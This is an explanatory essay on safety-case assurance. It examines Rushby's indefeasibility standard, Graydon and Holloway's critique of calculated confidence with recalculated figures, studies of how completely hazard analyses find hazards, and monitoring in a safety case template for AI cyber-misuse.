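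Philosophers have tried requiring that every defeater of a belief be defeated itself, but this seems to lead to an endless series of further defeaters. Rushby leaves the problem to them because engineers need well-justified beliefs, not a perfect definition of knowledge. That is sensible in practice, but it means "credible" has no exact definition.

### Does it give developers a real stopping point?

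In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby quotes the slogan "what you don't know can't hurt you!" for beliefs that meet this standard. An obvious objection is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby answers that the standard is valuable because it is so demanding, since developers have to argue that they have thought of everything.

Developers can tell only whether they can imagine another serious objection. If it had never occurred to Alice that clocks can stop, she might not have been able to imagine a serious objection either. Reviewers with different backgrounds make it less likely that an objection is missed, but no search can rule out an objection that nobody has imagined.

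Testing raises a separate problem, since the company could always run another test. Rushby distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A "noetic" defeater means that something is wrong or missing, such as tests on the wrong version of the software, and it can make the evidence worthless. A "graduated" defeater means only that there could be more evidence. Developers must eliminate noetic defeaters, but they can manage graduated ones, such as the possibility of more testing, by choosing a threshold for how much evidence is enough.

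Indefeasibility is more useful for showing that developers should keep working than for showing that they can stop. The robot's company has more work to do if a side-claim has no support or nobody has investigated an objection. Once it has dealt with everything on record, it still has to judge whether it has searched hard enough.

### Are real safety arguments inductive?

Cassano et al. and Chechik et al., among others, hold that safety arguments cannot be deductive because real systems are too complex and uncertain. Rushby "emphatically" rejects this view. In Assurance 2.0, uncertainty should be confined to the assessment of the evidence, and the reasoning from that evidence should have no gaps.

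The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a related problem about scientific laws. A metal bar expands in proportion to the change in its temperature, but not if something rigid encases it or somebody is hammering one end. The list of such exceptions has no obvious limit. Engineers are unlikely to be able to list every exception to a safety claim about a robot on a busy pavement if physicists cannot do so for a metal bar.

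Rushby replies that engineers should list the conditions they rely on and give evidence that the list is sufficient. An inductive argument leaves open the possibility of other conditions. With a deductive argument, the engineers say "this is where we make our stand", so reviewers know what to attack.

Anyone can make an inductive argument deductive by adding the premise that nothing else matters. This does not make the conclusion more likely, because doubt about the inference becomes doubt about the new premise. The critics are therefore right that deductive form does not reduce uncertainty, though it does make the uncertainty easier to find, as Rushby argues.

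The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the premises and conclusion of a safety case are only "reasonable or plausible". They ask for steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Even this standard assumes that engineers understand the system almost completely, since otherwise they could not state all the conditions.

Hafver and colleagues accept much of this approach but object to treating a side-claim like any other subclaim. They think a false side-claim makes the step invalid and should leave the conclusion uncertain, whereas a false necessary subclaim in a valid step should make the conclusion false. For example, a robot whose emergency stop does not adequately address the risk of collision is not acceptably safe, so it seems too mild to call the claim that it is safe "unsupported".

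Their rule works in that example because the robot cannot be safe without an adequate stop. It would fail if a company argued that its software never causes collisions because it contains no faults. A trivial fault would make the no-faults subclaim false, but the software might still never cause a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this difference in principle, but their tool does not interpret the wording of claims, so it marks the conclusion as unsupported in both cases.

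## The case against calculating confidence before the methods are tested

Researchers who propose a way to calculate confidence usually demonstrate it on an example, where it gives a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway think this proves very little, because a method can handle one example well and still mislead an assessor about the next system. In their 2016 study for NASA, they asked for much better evidence before anyone uses calculated confidence to help decide whether a critical system may go into service.

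They object to calculating confidence, as either a probability or a Dempster–Shafer belief, until somebody shows that the figures are right often enough to rely on. They do not offer a rival definition of confidence.

### Twelve techniques

Graydon and Holloway found twelve techniques for calculating confidence in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something closely related, and one took a weighted average of scores. For eight techniques, the papers suggested that the results could help people decide whether a system was safe or secure enough to use. Only two techniques had any evidence from people other than their authors. The rest relied on worked examples or on the reputation of the underlying mathematics.

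A method for calculating confidence can obey sensible mathematical rules and still give the wrong answer. Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, note that their method obeys four such rules. One is that if every factor gets the same grade, the overall result must get that grade too. Graydon and Holloway point out that always taking the weaker of two grades, or taking their average, would also obey all four rules. These methods would give different answers, and the rules do not show which is right.

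For each technique, Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the original example, then varied it to see whether the technique would give an implausible result. Where possible they kept the original weights and formulas, so that supporters could not easily blame a bad result on misuse. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. The other three did not pass the test either, because two had no worked example they could reproduce and the third had an example that was unsuitable for variation.

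Graydon and Holloway sometimes had difficulty reproducing the examples. They had to ask for access to Cyra and Górski's software because the papers left out functions that the calculation needed. They found the missing settings for Denney and colleagues' drone network by trial and error. A regulator would have the same trouble checking a developer's confidence figure.

A single bad result shows that a technique can be wrong even when an example of its use looks plausible, though not that the technique is usually wrong. It is up to the technique's supporters to find out how often it fails.

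### Bad evidence that hardly changes the result

Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee published one of the Dempster–Shafer techniques in 2013. An analyst gives each item of evidence three numbers that add up to one: its sufficiency, its insufficiency and the remaining uncertainty. In their example, the top-level claim is that the engineers have eliminated every identified hazard or reduced it enough. The sufficiency of the argument for this claim is the unweighted average of the figures for the individual hazards.

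Graydon and Holloway extended the example from two hazards to 21. For 20 of them, a formal proof supports the claim that the engineers have eliminated the hazard, with a sufficiency of 0.800. A fault tree and test results support the claim about the remaining hazard, with a combined sufficiency of 0.815. The average is:

(20 × 0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the proving software for one hazard, so that the proof does not show what the engineers wanted it to show. Graydon and Holloway reduce the sufficiency of that proof to 0.050 and raise its insufficiency to 0.900. The average becomes:

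(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The system may now have an untreated hazard, but the result has fallen by less than 0.04. Ayoub and colleagues set no exact pass mark, but they rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument would pass.

Direct evidence of danger makes little difference to the average either. In another version, operating records show that one hazard occurs far more often than the safety case allows. The sufficiency for that hazard falls from 0.815 to 0.326, but the average falls only to 0.777. A delivery robot with a brake known to fail could pass in the same way if the company had good evidence about twenty other hazards.

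An average describes the typical hazard, but the claim is about every hazard, so one untreated hazard makes the claim false. Giving the more dangerous hazards larger weights would help, but good evidence about the others would still raise the average.

Graydon and Holloway found that six of the twelve techniques let good evidence mask missing or contrary evidence. They do not consider this fault necessarily fatal, since engineers should investigate a failed test whatever the overall figure. But they worry that an analyst could use a good figure as a reason not to investigate.

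### The same hazards under fewer names

The number of hazards in a safety case depends partly on how the engineers describe them. The robot's engineers could list collision as one hazard, or list collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars separately. Regrouping the hazards changes neither the robot nor the evidence, so it should not change anyone's confidence much.

To test this, Graydon and Holloway took the version with the worthless proof and merged 19 well-supported hazards into one broad hazard, leaving three hazards in total. They report that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079 and uncertainty rose to 0.868, so an argument that had passed would now fail.

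The 0.079 appears to be an arithmetic slip. The sufficiencies for the three hazards are 0.800, 0.050 and 0.815, which add up to 1.665. Dividing that by 21, the old number of hazards, gives 0.079. But the technique divides by the current number, which is three:

(0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence for all | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
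| 21 hazards, worthless proof for one | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| 21 hazards, operating records contradict the claim about one | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| 3 hazards after merging, worthless proof for one (as published) | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |
| 3 hazards after merging, worthless proof for one (recalculated) | 0.555 | 0.370 | 0.075 |

The corrected figures still support the complaint, but less strongly. The result drops by 0.21 only because the engineers renamed some hazards. However, the uncertainty stays low, so merging no longer clearly turns a pass into a failure. By Ayoub and colleagues' rough test, the technique might even accept an argument with almost no support for one of three hazards.

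A supporter could answer that the merged hazard should have a weight of 19, which would bring the result back to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway reply that the papers give advice on choosing weights only through their examples, which use equal weights whenever they weight a list of hazards. An analyst who saw only the merged list would have no reason to choose 19. Three of the twelve techniques were sensitive to grouping in this way.

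### Other implausible results

Some of the faults lie in the questions assessors answer rather than in how a technique combines numbers. In Nair and colleagues' method, an assessor answers questions about each item of evidence. For a list of hazards, these include whether different people wrote and checked it, and whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine that one engineer writes the list and another checks it, and that both have a long record of incompetence. Their manager has documented everything, including the incompetence. An assessor could truthfully answer "absolutely" to every question, and the method would then give very high confidence in the list.

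Another technique, from the SERENE project, considers the frequency of a system's failures separately from their severity. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems whose failures have the same frequencies and severities, but paired differently. The worst failure is among the rarest in the first system and the most common in the second. The second system is about a million times riskier, yet the technique gives both the same result. It could not distinguish a robot that often brushes against hedges and very rarely hits a child from one that does the reverse.

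Cyra and Górski's technique can exaggerate small doubts, because for some arguments it multiplies figures instead of averaging them. In one example, the analyst is sure that the engineers have dealt adequately with four of 20 hazards, has very high confidence about 13 and has high confidence about the other three, yet the technique gives very low confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway call this implausible, but small doubts about 20 treatments can add up to a large one if safety depends on all of them. Their stronger point is that the technique gives the same "very low" rating when there is almost no evidence about one hazard and certainty about the rest, so an assessor who saw only the rating could not tell the two situations apart.

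One further technique still gave 86% confidence in safety when the analyst almost completely distrusted the list of hazards.

### Inputs, pass marks and false precision

Even a technique without these faults would need trustworthy figures to start from. Some industries have data on how often components fail, but there are no similar data on how strongly a clean test report or a formal proof supports a particular kind of claim. Many of the papers tell the analyst to get these figures from experts, but Graydon and Holloway found no substantial evidence in any of them that the experts' figures are good enough.

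The analyst may also need many figures. One technique requires nine probabilities and a further table of probabilities for every step of reasoning, and a full safety case can have thousands of steps and citations of evidence.

Few of the papers explain how to use the confidence figure a technique produces. If a technique gives 80% confidence, an assessor needs to know whether that is too little to put the system into service, just enough or more than enough. Without a pass mark, the technique is also hard to test, because it produces no decisions that researchers could check for errors.

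Finally, Graydon and Holloway worry about false precision. A figure such as 0.765 looks like a measurement, and readers may trust it more than the word "fairly", even if both rest on the same guesswork. People on both sides of the dispute recognise this danger. Graydon and Holloway take the phrase "superficially plausible nonsense" from Littlewood, who later co-wrote *Confidence*, one of the main arguments for using probability.

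### Evidence from students, experts and practitioners

Cyra and Górski did test their technique on people. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology, gave them a two-hour lecture and divided them into three groups, one for each type of argument. They gave each student five simple arguments, said how good the premises were and asked the student to rate each conclusion on two scales, one with four options from "acceptable" to "rejectable" and one with six levels of confidence from none to "for sure".

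The students also rated some conclusions a second time with the same information. Their two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories, depending on the scale and the type of argument, where one category is the gap between "high" and "very high" confidence. The students' answers differed from the technique's by about the same amount, 0.66 to 1.10 categories. These figures are root mean squares, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large differences.

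Graydon and Holloway call these results encouraging because the technique agreed with the students nearly as well as the students agreed with themselves. But Cyra and Górski checked the technique against the same student answers they had used to set its scaling functions, and a technique will usually fit the data used to adjust it. Experienced assessors might also judge arguments differently from students.

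A bigger limitation is that nobody knew the right answers. If the students were generally too trusting, a technique that matched their judgements would produce too much confidence. The experiment could show at best that the technique imitates unaided judgement, but many of its supporters hope it will improve on that judgement.

Nair and colleagues asked safety experts for their opinions instead. The experts saw a short presentation and a video of the software, then filled in a questionnaire. Nine people had replied by the time of the 2014 report, and six of them agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. The number of respondents later rose to 21. Four of them strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral.

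These answers show that the experts liked the idea, but are weak evidence that the method is accurate. Graydon and Holloway note that survey participants sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want. The experts also had no data on how often the method was right.

All nine experts agreed that the method's results were easy to interpret, but an example in the 2014 report shows what a survey like this can miss. An assessor's answers about a hazard list gave 0.10 of the belief to "medium" trustworthiness, 0.45 to "high" and 0.28 to "very high", and left 0.17 as doubt. Most of the belief is on "high" or above, but Nair and colleagues summarise the result as "medium". They seem to have sorted the five amounts by size (0, 0, 0.10, 0.28 and 0.45) and taken the middle one, when they should have found the middle of the distribution, which is "high". They also use the 0.10 to conclude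 that the assessor has "very low" confidence in the assessment, although only 0.17 was left as doubt.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, who described several barriers to using formal methods of assessing confidence, including the extra work and a lack of good guidance. Some found the results subjective or hard to interpret, and some doubted that the methods were trustworthy. Diemert and colleagues concluded that the published methods do not meet practitioners' needs, and advised researchers to connect new methods to existing practice and confirm that the methods can be trusted.

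The interviews do not show that the practitioners' own methods work any better, only that people use them and what they think of them.

### The knowledge behind a number

Hafver and colleagues raise a problem that even perfect arithmetic would not solve. You cannot tell from a number how it was chosen, and combining several numbers loses that information. An assessor who sees only the robot's combined figure of 0.84 cannot tell that the 0.95 for the emergency stop came from a thousand braking tests while the 0.90 for the hazard list came from a meeting.

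They therefore suggest judging the strength of knowledge behind each claim, an idea they take from research on risk. In their version, knowledge is strong only if it meets four conditions:

- The evidence points clearly in one direction, there is enough of it, and somebody has looked for evidence on the other side.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial, and somebody has looked for hidden assumptions and biases.
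- It comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
- The people who produced it used recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have approved the new methods they used.

If the knowledge is strong, the assessor marks the claim true or false. If it isn't, the assessor may treat the claim as an assumption, provided the developer can reliably enforce the claim or detect when it stops being true. Otherwise the assessor marks it uncertain.

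Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of structures. The developer wants to claim that the tool is as good as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Tests show that the tool finds cracks as well as experts do from the same photographs. But the experts might find more cracks in person, and nobody knows enough to rule this out, so the top-level claim is uncertain. The robot's completeness claim would probably be uncertain too, because nobody watched the robot in traffic to look for hazards that the engineers had missed.

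An assessor who reads "uncertain" at least knows there is a gap to investigate, which a figure of 0.84 might obscure. But the rule is very strict, because one uncertain claim can make the whole case uncertain, and Hafver and colleagues think nobody should accept an uncertain case. In a case with hundreds of claims, assessors would be tempted to call weak knowledge strong. They could also disagree about how much evidence is "enough" to meet the conditions. Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested the method on real cases, so Graydon and Holloway's objection applies to it too.

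### Three tests

Graydon and Holloway suggest that researchers test for repeatability, for insensitivity to harmless differences between arguments, and for predictive power.

Researchers would test repeatability by having several suitable people apply the same technique to the same argument. If their results differ widely, the technique is not measuring confidence. Similar results would not prove that it is, because a technique that always produced "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

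In the test for harmless differences, researchers would describe a system to several teams and ask each to write its own safety argument. The arguments would differ. For the robot, one team might list collision as a single hazard while another divided it into three. As long as all the arguments are acceptable, the technique should give similar results for each. The calculation with merged hazards is a small version of this test, and Ayoub and colleagues' technique does badly on it.

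Predictive power matters most and is the hardest to test. To test it, researchers would collect many past safety cases and check whether the systems with higher calculated confidence had fewer accidents and incidents. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that accidents are rare and that most safety cases are confidential. Regulators also tend to refuse to approve systems they have little confidence in, so the record would contain few of the low-confidence cases that researchers most need for comparison.

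The comparison would also have to allow for the difference between confidence and risk. One company might be 99% confident that its brake fails at most once in 100 uses, and another 80% confident that its brake fails at most once in a million uses. The first company could easily have more accidents, even if both confidence figures were right. It would be better to check how often the claims turned out true, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose, or at least to compare systems whose developers made similar claims.

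### Whether unaided judgement is any better

Supporters of calculation can reply that an assessor has to reach a decision somehow, and that nobody has properly tested unaided judgement either. The papers on five of the twelve techniques suggested that calculation would be more accurate than unaided reasoning, and two of them argued that people are bad at drawing complex conclusions from uncertain information. Some evidence supports this. Cyra and Górski's students were not fully consistent in their own judgements, and the 12 experts who judged a nuclear safety function for Bloomfield and colleagues split into two groups with very different views.

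Expressing confidence in words does not avoid the problem, as the "fair chance" in Bloomfield and Rushby's Bay of Pigs example shows. Two assessors who write 0.7 and 0.95 at least know they have something to discuss.

Graydon and Holloway answer that a calculation may be riskier than a verbal judgement of the same quality, because readers may trust it more. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment on whether assessors trust calculations more. They accept that systematic methods can have advantages, but point out that methods without numbers can be systematic too and that a systematic method can still be wrong.

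Supporters' reply is a good reason to test judgement as well as calculation, but it is not evidence that calculation is reliable. A fair comparison would give the same safety cases, some with known faults, to assessors who use a technique and to assessors who do not. If the first group caught more of the faults without rejecting more of the good cases, that would be a strong reason to use the technique.

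Supporters could also argue that a technique works well in ordinary cases even if it sometimes gives absurd results. Graydon and Holloway agree that this is possible, but say that showing it would require studies of typical analysts and typical arguments. They do not claim that probability theory or Dempster–Shafer theory is wrong. Their recommendation concerns the decision to put a critical system into service or keep it there, so a company could still use a rough calculation to choose where to look for problems. A mistake there would mostly waste some of the engineers' time.

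### Work since 2016

Since Graydon and Holloway published their study in *Safety Science* in 2017, other researchers have designed methods to avoid the counterexamples. Bloomfield and Rushby say their 2025 rules avoid them. But the newer work is mainly more methods and worked examples. No published study appears to have shown that calculated confidence predicts which safety claims turn out to be true.

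Nešić and colleagues made one of the more direct attempts by running their own method on versions of the NASA counterexamples. With 20 hazards and good evidence for all of them, the method gave a belief of at least 0.56 that the system was safe. When the evidence for one hazard was missing, or new evidence contradicted the claim about one, this lower limit fell to 0.057, which is a much more sensible response than a fall from 0.801 to 0.765.

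Most of the fall comes directly from an input. To represent the missing or contrary evidence, Nešić and colleagues lowered one figure from about 0.99 to 0.1, and the method carried the roughly tenfold drop through to the top-level claim. The example therefore shows that the method does not hide a serious problem once somebody has entered it, but not that assessors would choose the right figures.

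The method also did well when evidence was missing and there were only two hazards, giving 0.08 instead of 0.057. The number of hazards mattered more when the evidence was good, with a result of 0.81 for two hazards and 0.56 for 20. Nešić and colleagues consider this realistic, because there are more reasons to doubt a system with more imperfectly treated hazards. They are right if the extra hazards are new dangers. If the engineers have only split one hazard into 19 narrower ones, confidence should stay the same. They would then have to give each narrow claim a higher figure than the broad one had, because keeping the old figure would lower the result for the same robot.

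Nešić and colleagues set many of their inputs by hand, partly to get a starting result close to the one in the NASA study. They left the choice of a pass mark to future work. They conclude that people can trust the result if the inputs are reliable, but an assessor would still have to ask an expert for many of those inputs.

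## Whether all hazards have been identified

Reliable inputs are hardest to get for the claim that all hazards have been identified, because anyone who rates it has to judge hazards that are not on the list. This is a problem for every definition of confidence, since a missing hazard does not appear in the tree.

The robot's company could say "we have treated every identified hazard" or "we have treated every hazard". It can support the first claim by going through its list of identified hazards. But if the engineers never thought of the cyclist, the first claim can be true while the robot is still dangerous.

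Published examples sometimes make only the narrower claim. Ayoub and colleagues' top-level claim covered only identified hazards, so their example did not require the list to be complete. Graydon and Holloway's own test argument had separate subclaims that the engineers had identified all significant hazards and that they had eliminated or sufficiently reduced all the identified ones. Leaving out the completeness claim can make a case look stronger. If the robot's company dropped that claim and multiplied the other two figures, its confidence would rise from 0.84 to 0.93, although it would know no more about the robot.

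Barrett and colleagues therefore advise developers to add a completeness claim wherever a step assumes that all the relevant cases have been identified. In their template safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) often leave side-claims out of the diagrams to save space, but they say that a real safety case must state and justify them. A company that copied the diagrams without adding the side-claims would have no obvious place to record doubt about its hazard list.

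### Where to record the doubt

Once the completeness claim is in the tree, an assessor can record doubt about it in several ways:

| Method | Before anyone thinks of the cyclist | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 that the list is complete | Zero for the old list, and a new estimate for the longer one |
| Belief with room for ignorance | 0.90 belief, 0.10 uncommitted | Complete disbelief in the old list, and a new opinion of the longer one |
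| Defeater | "The engineers may have missed a hazard" | "The robot may brake too sharply for a cyclist behind it" |
| Side-claim | Records show that the engineers diligently used an accepted method | The records are still accurate, but the claim they supported was false |

Neither probability theory nor Dempster–Shafer theory explains why the doubt should be 0.10 rather than 0.02 or 0.40.

A defeater doesn't need a number, and Bloomfield and Rushby allow it to be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The company can answer the specific defeater about the cyclist by changing how the robot brakes. The general defeater is that the engineers may have missed a hazard. To refute it, the company would have to show that they had missed none, which is the completeness claim again. In practice, the company would probably have to accept it as a residual doubt.

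Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues concede that completeness is generally hard to demonstrate, and ask developers to show that they used all reasonable means. They suggest evidence such as minutes of review meetings, simulation results, and reports of incidents during operation. The incident reports would be direct evidence about hazards, but a new robot has none yet.

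Minutes and records of method are evidence of how people looked for hazards. They support the claim that all hazards have been identified only if diligent use of the method usually finds all the hazards that matter. Researchers can test whether it does.

### A calculation in which completeness hardly matters

One of the twelve techniques in the NASA study shows what can happen when a calculation includes completeness but gives it too little influence. Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng proposed a Bayesian network for a single step of reasoning. In their example, the premise is that the engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and the conclusion is that the system is safe. Confidence in the premise is 90%, and confidence that the list of hazards is complete is 85%. Graydon and Holloway changed only the second figure:

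| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An assessor who was almost certain that the engineers had missed a significant hazard would still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

The reason is in the network's probability table. The network multiplies the 90% by the probability that the premises are "adequate", which it sets as follows:

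- If the list is complete, the premises are certainly adequate.
- If the list is incomplete and somebody could obtain the missing information, there is a 0.8 chance that they are adequate.
- If the list is incomplete and nobody could obtain the missing information, they are certainly adequate.

With c for confidence in completeness and q for the chance that the missing information is obtainable, this gives:

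confidence in safety = 0.90 × [1 − 0.2 × q × (1 − c)]

The published results are consistent with a q of 0.20. For c = 0.001, the formula then gives 0.90 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.999), or 0.864. The study's list of inputs appears to give q as 0.85, which would lower the result to 0.747. Even if q were 1 and c were zero, confidence in safety would be 0.72, the lowest value this formula can give.

The last line of the probability table is the strangest, because it treats a hazard that nobody could discover as harmless. Perhaps Zhao and colleagues meant that the engineers had done all they could. That might be a fair way to judge the engineers, but such a hazard can still injure someone. Zhao and colleagues did call the table "very arbitrary" and said that experts and stakeholders should discuss the figures in practice.

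With q at 0.20, the network in effect assumes a 96% chance that the premises are adequate even when the list is incomplete. This would be reasonable if missed hazards were nearly always trivial, but Graydon and Holloway take the completeness figure to be about significant hazards. In the pessimistic case, replacing the 96% with 50% would reduce confidence in safety to about 45%, and replacing it with zero, which amounts to multiplying the two confidence figures, would reduce it to 0.09%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how likely a system is to be safe when its engineers have missed a hazard. Nešić and colleagues designed their method to avoid having to estimate this.

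### What different teams find

If hazard analysis reliably found every important hazard, two competent teams analysing the same system should produce similar lists. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this at a London service whose pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

One group used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), in which a team asks how each step of a process could fail and rates the likelihood and severity of each failure. The other used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a quicker method based on questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups met separately on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the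 service's work.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The groups did not agree any better on the serious risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. The SWIFT group's list fully matched none of these and partly matched five. One of the seven missing from the SWIFT list was that staff might record the wrong dose.

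Both groups also missed problems that the service already knew about. Earlier incident investigations had found that communication with other services, particularly family doctors, was a main source of trouble, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the service takes blood samples. Potts and colleagues partly blame the diagram both groups used, which covered only work under the service's direct control. The most serious risks seemed to arise when patients moved between this service and others.

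Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. This is a reason not to rely on engineers' own estimates of completeness, because people who have just finished a hazard analysis do not know which hazards they missed.

The participants were new to these methods, and the HFMEA workshop was shorter than experts often recommend. The groups also differed in both people and method, so either could have caused the disagreement. In an experiment at two hospitals in one English health trust, two teams both used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the general method from which HFMEA comes, to study how staff give patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so changing the people was enough to produce very different results.

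Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had listed. In two, someone had prescribed the wrong route for giving the drug. The other seven were missed doses, the most common type of incident in the records. Neither team listed missed doses, although they are not an obscure danger and the teams included people who worked with these drugs. Incident reports cannot show everything the teams missed, because they include only failures that have already happened and that somebody reported.

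The choice of method seems to matter too. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared FMEA and fault trees with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with Leveson that also looks for unsafe interactions between parts that are working as designed. On average, participants who used STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those who used FMEA, and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault tree users, so the extra time may explain some of the advantage. FMEA and fault trees are both well accepted, so evidence that engineers used "a well-accepted method" does not show that they used the most effective one.

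An aircraft manufacturer's hazard analysis takes far longer than a workshop and involves specialists, so it probably misses a smaller share of the hazards. But a developer who relies on this should have evidence of how much smaller that share is. Without that evidence, one diligent analysis only modestly supports a claim that all hazards have been identified. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with records of past incidents, but say it is still an open question how much analysis is enough.

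### Estimating how many hazards are missing

The overlap between two lists can also help estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If few of the fish in the second catch have marks, the lake probably contains many more fish than they have caught.

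Potts and colleagues treated their two workshops as the two catches and used a standard formula, in which n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of hazards on both:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

They counted each partial match as half a match. The number of matches depends slightly on which list one starts from, and the average is 22.75. The estimate is 62 × 73 / 23.75 − 1, or about 190 risks. The groups had found about 110 different risks between them, so about 80 were on neither list.

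The estimate depends heavily on how people count partial matches. It is about 258 if partial matches do not count and about 150 if they count in full. When two researchers first compared the lists independently, they reached only moderate agreement about which risks matched.

The same formula gives about 144 possible failures for the antibiotic teams, who had found 83 between them, or 58%. This is close to the 59% of reported incidents that were of types on their lists. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it is probably luck, because there were only 22 incidents and most of those not covered by the lists were of a single type.

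Capture–recapture in this form makes three assumptions that are doubtful for hazards:

- The searches are independent, so finding a hazard in one does not make it more likely that the other will find it.
- Within each search, every hazard is equally easy to find.
- The number of hazards is fixed, although engineers can divide one hazard into several.

If some hazards are obvious and others obscure, both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. If the methods lead the teams to look at different parts of the system, the overlap will be small and the estimate may be too high. The clinic's groups shared a diagram and facilitators, so the estimate of 190 may well be too low. It could hardly include risks outside the diagram, which neither group had much chance of finding.

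Suppose two teams each list 10 hazards for the robot, and 8 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 hazards, and the formula gives a total of 12.4, which suggests that almost nothing is missing. But if both teams worked from drawings of the robot without looking at the street, neither would think of the cyclist. A large overlap is therefore reassuring only if the teams had different information and tended to miss different hazards, though a small overlap is still a good reason to distrust a hazard list.

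These estimates also show how hard it is to justify a claim that every hazard has been found. If the robot has 12 hazards that matter and the engineers' chances of finding them are independent, they need about a 99.1% chance of finding each one to have a 90% chance of finding them all. Each clinic workshop found only about a third of the risks on the other's list. At that rate, reaching 99.1% would take 12 independent workshops. Hazards that could kill someone may be easier to find than the average risk at a clinic, but the poor agreement about the highest-rated risks gives little reason to assume so.

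### Monitoring for hazards that nobody can describe

A developer who cannot find every hazard in advance can promise to watch for new ones once the system is in use. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template safety case for an AI model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Nobody can test whether a model could assist with a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring for new kinds after release. Barrett and colleagues worked with this template and found that relying on such monitoring leads to a circular argument.

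In Barrett and colleagues' expanded version, the developer claims that it would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day allowed for detection. But attackers try to avoid detection, and sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. When Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of experts, the average estimate was a 71% chance that cyber risks could outpace monitoring. They expected developers to reduce such doubts with further work, but some doubt would probably remain. The circle is then as follows:

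1. The developer cannot rule out unknown hazards, so it relies on monitoring.
2. Nobody can be sure that the monitoring will detect something unknown, so there is a residual doubt about the monitoring.
3. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer has to assess the risk from that doubt before accepting it.
4. To assess the risk, the developer needs to know about the hazards that it could not identify in the first place.

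The same thing can happen if the company records the robot's near misses, because somebody has to decide what counts as one. If the robot records only objects that come close to its front, a cyclist who swerves behind it will not appear in the data. The company could then mistake a lack of reports for evidence that its list of hazards is complete.

Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, by arguing that the system could cope well enough even with hazards nobody foresaw. Another partial solution is to watch for harm instead of particular hazards. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues point out that it may be fairly easy to justify a complete list of accident categories, because the categories can be as general as the severity of injuries and the number of people hurt. The company could investigate every injury near the robot, including any whose cause it had not predicted.

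This works only if the first accidents are minor enough to learn from. The company could make that more likely by keeping the robot light and slow, which limits the damage from many hazards nobody has thought of. This resembles Strigini's backup claims, because it limits the harm if the main claim is false. But it relies on assumptions about how people get hurt. For example, even a light, slow robot could make a cyclist swerve into the path of a lorry.

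## Whether the hazard treatments work

An engineer who doubts the robot's emergency stop can test it, and a failed test reveals a definite problem. Doubt about the list of hazards is harder to deal with because the engineers do not know what to test for. If they search for new hazards and find nothing, either there are none or they searched badly.

Engineers can also analyse a treatment's design, but Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones's warning that a mathematical proof can establish only that a program satisfies its specification. If the specification allows too long a braking distance, software that satisfies it can still stop the robot too late. Tests of the real brake could reveal this mistake, but engineers can seldom run enough of them to show that failures are as rare as a safety case claims.

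### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose the stop works in all n of its tests and the engineers know nothing else about it. If they start by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives:

chance of no failure in the next n uses = (n + 1) / (2n + 1)

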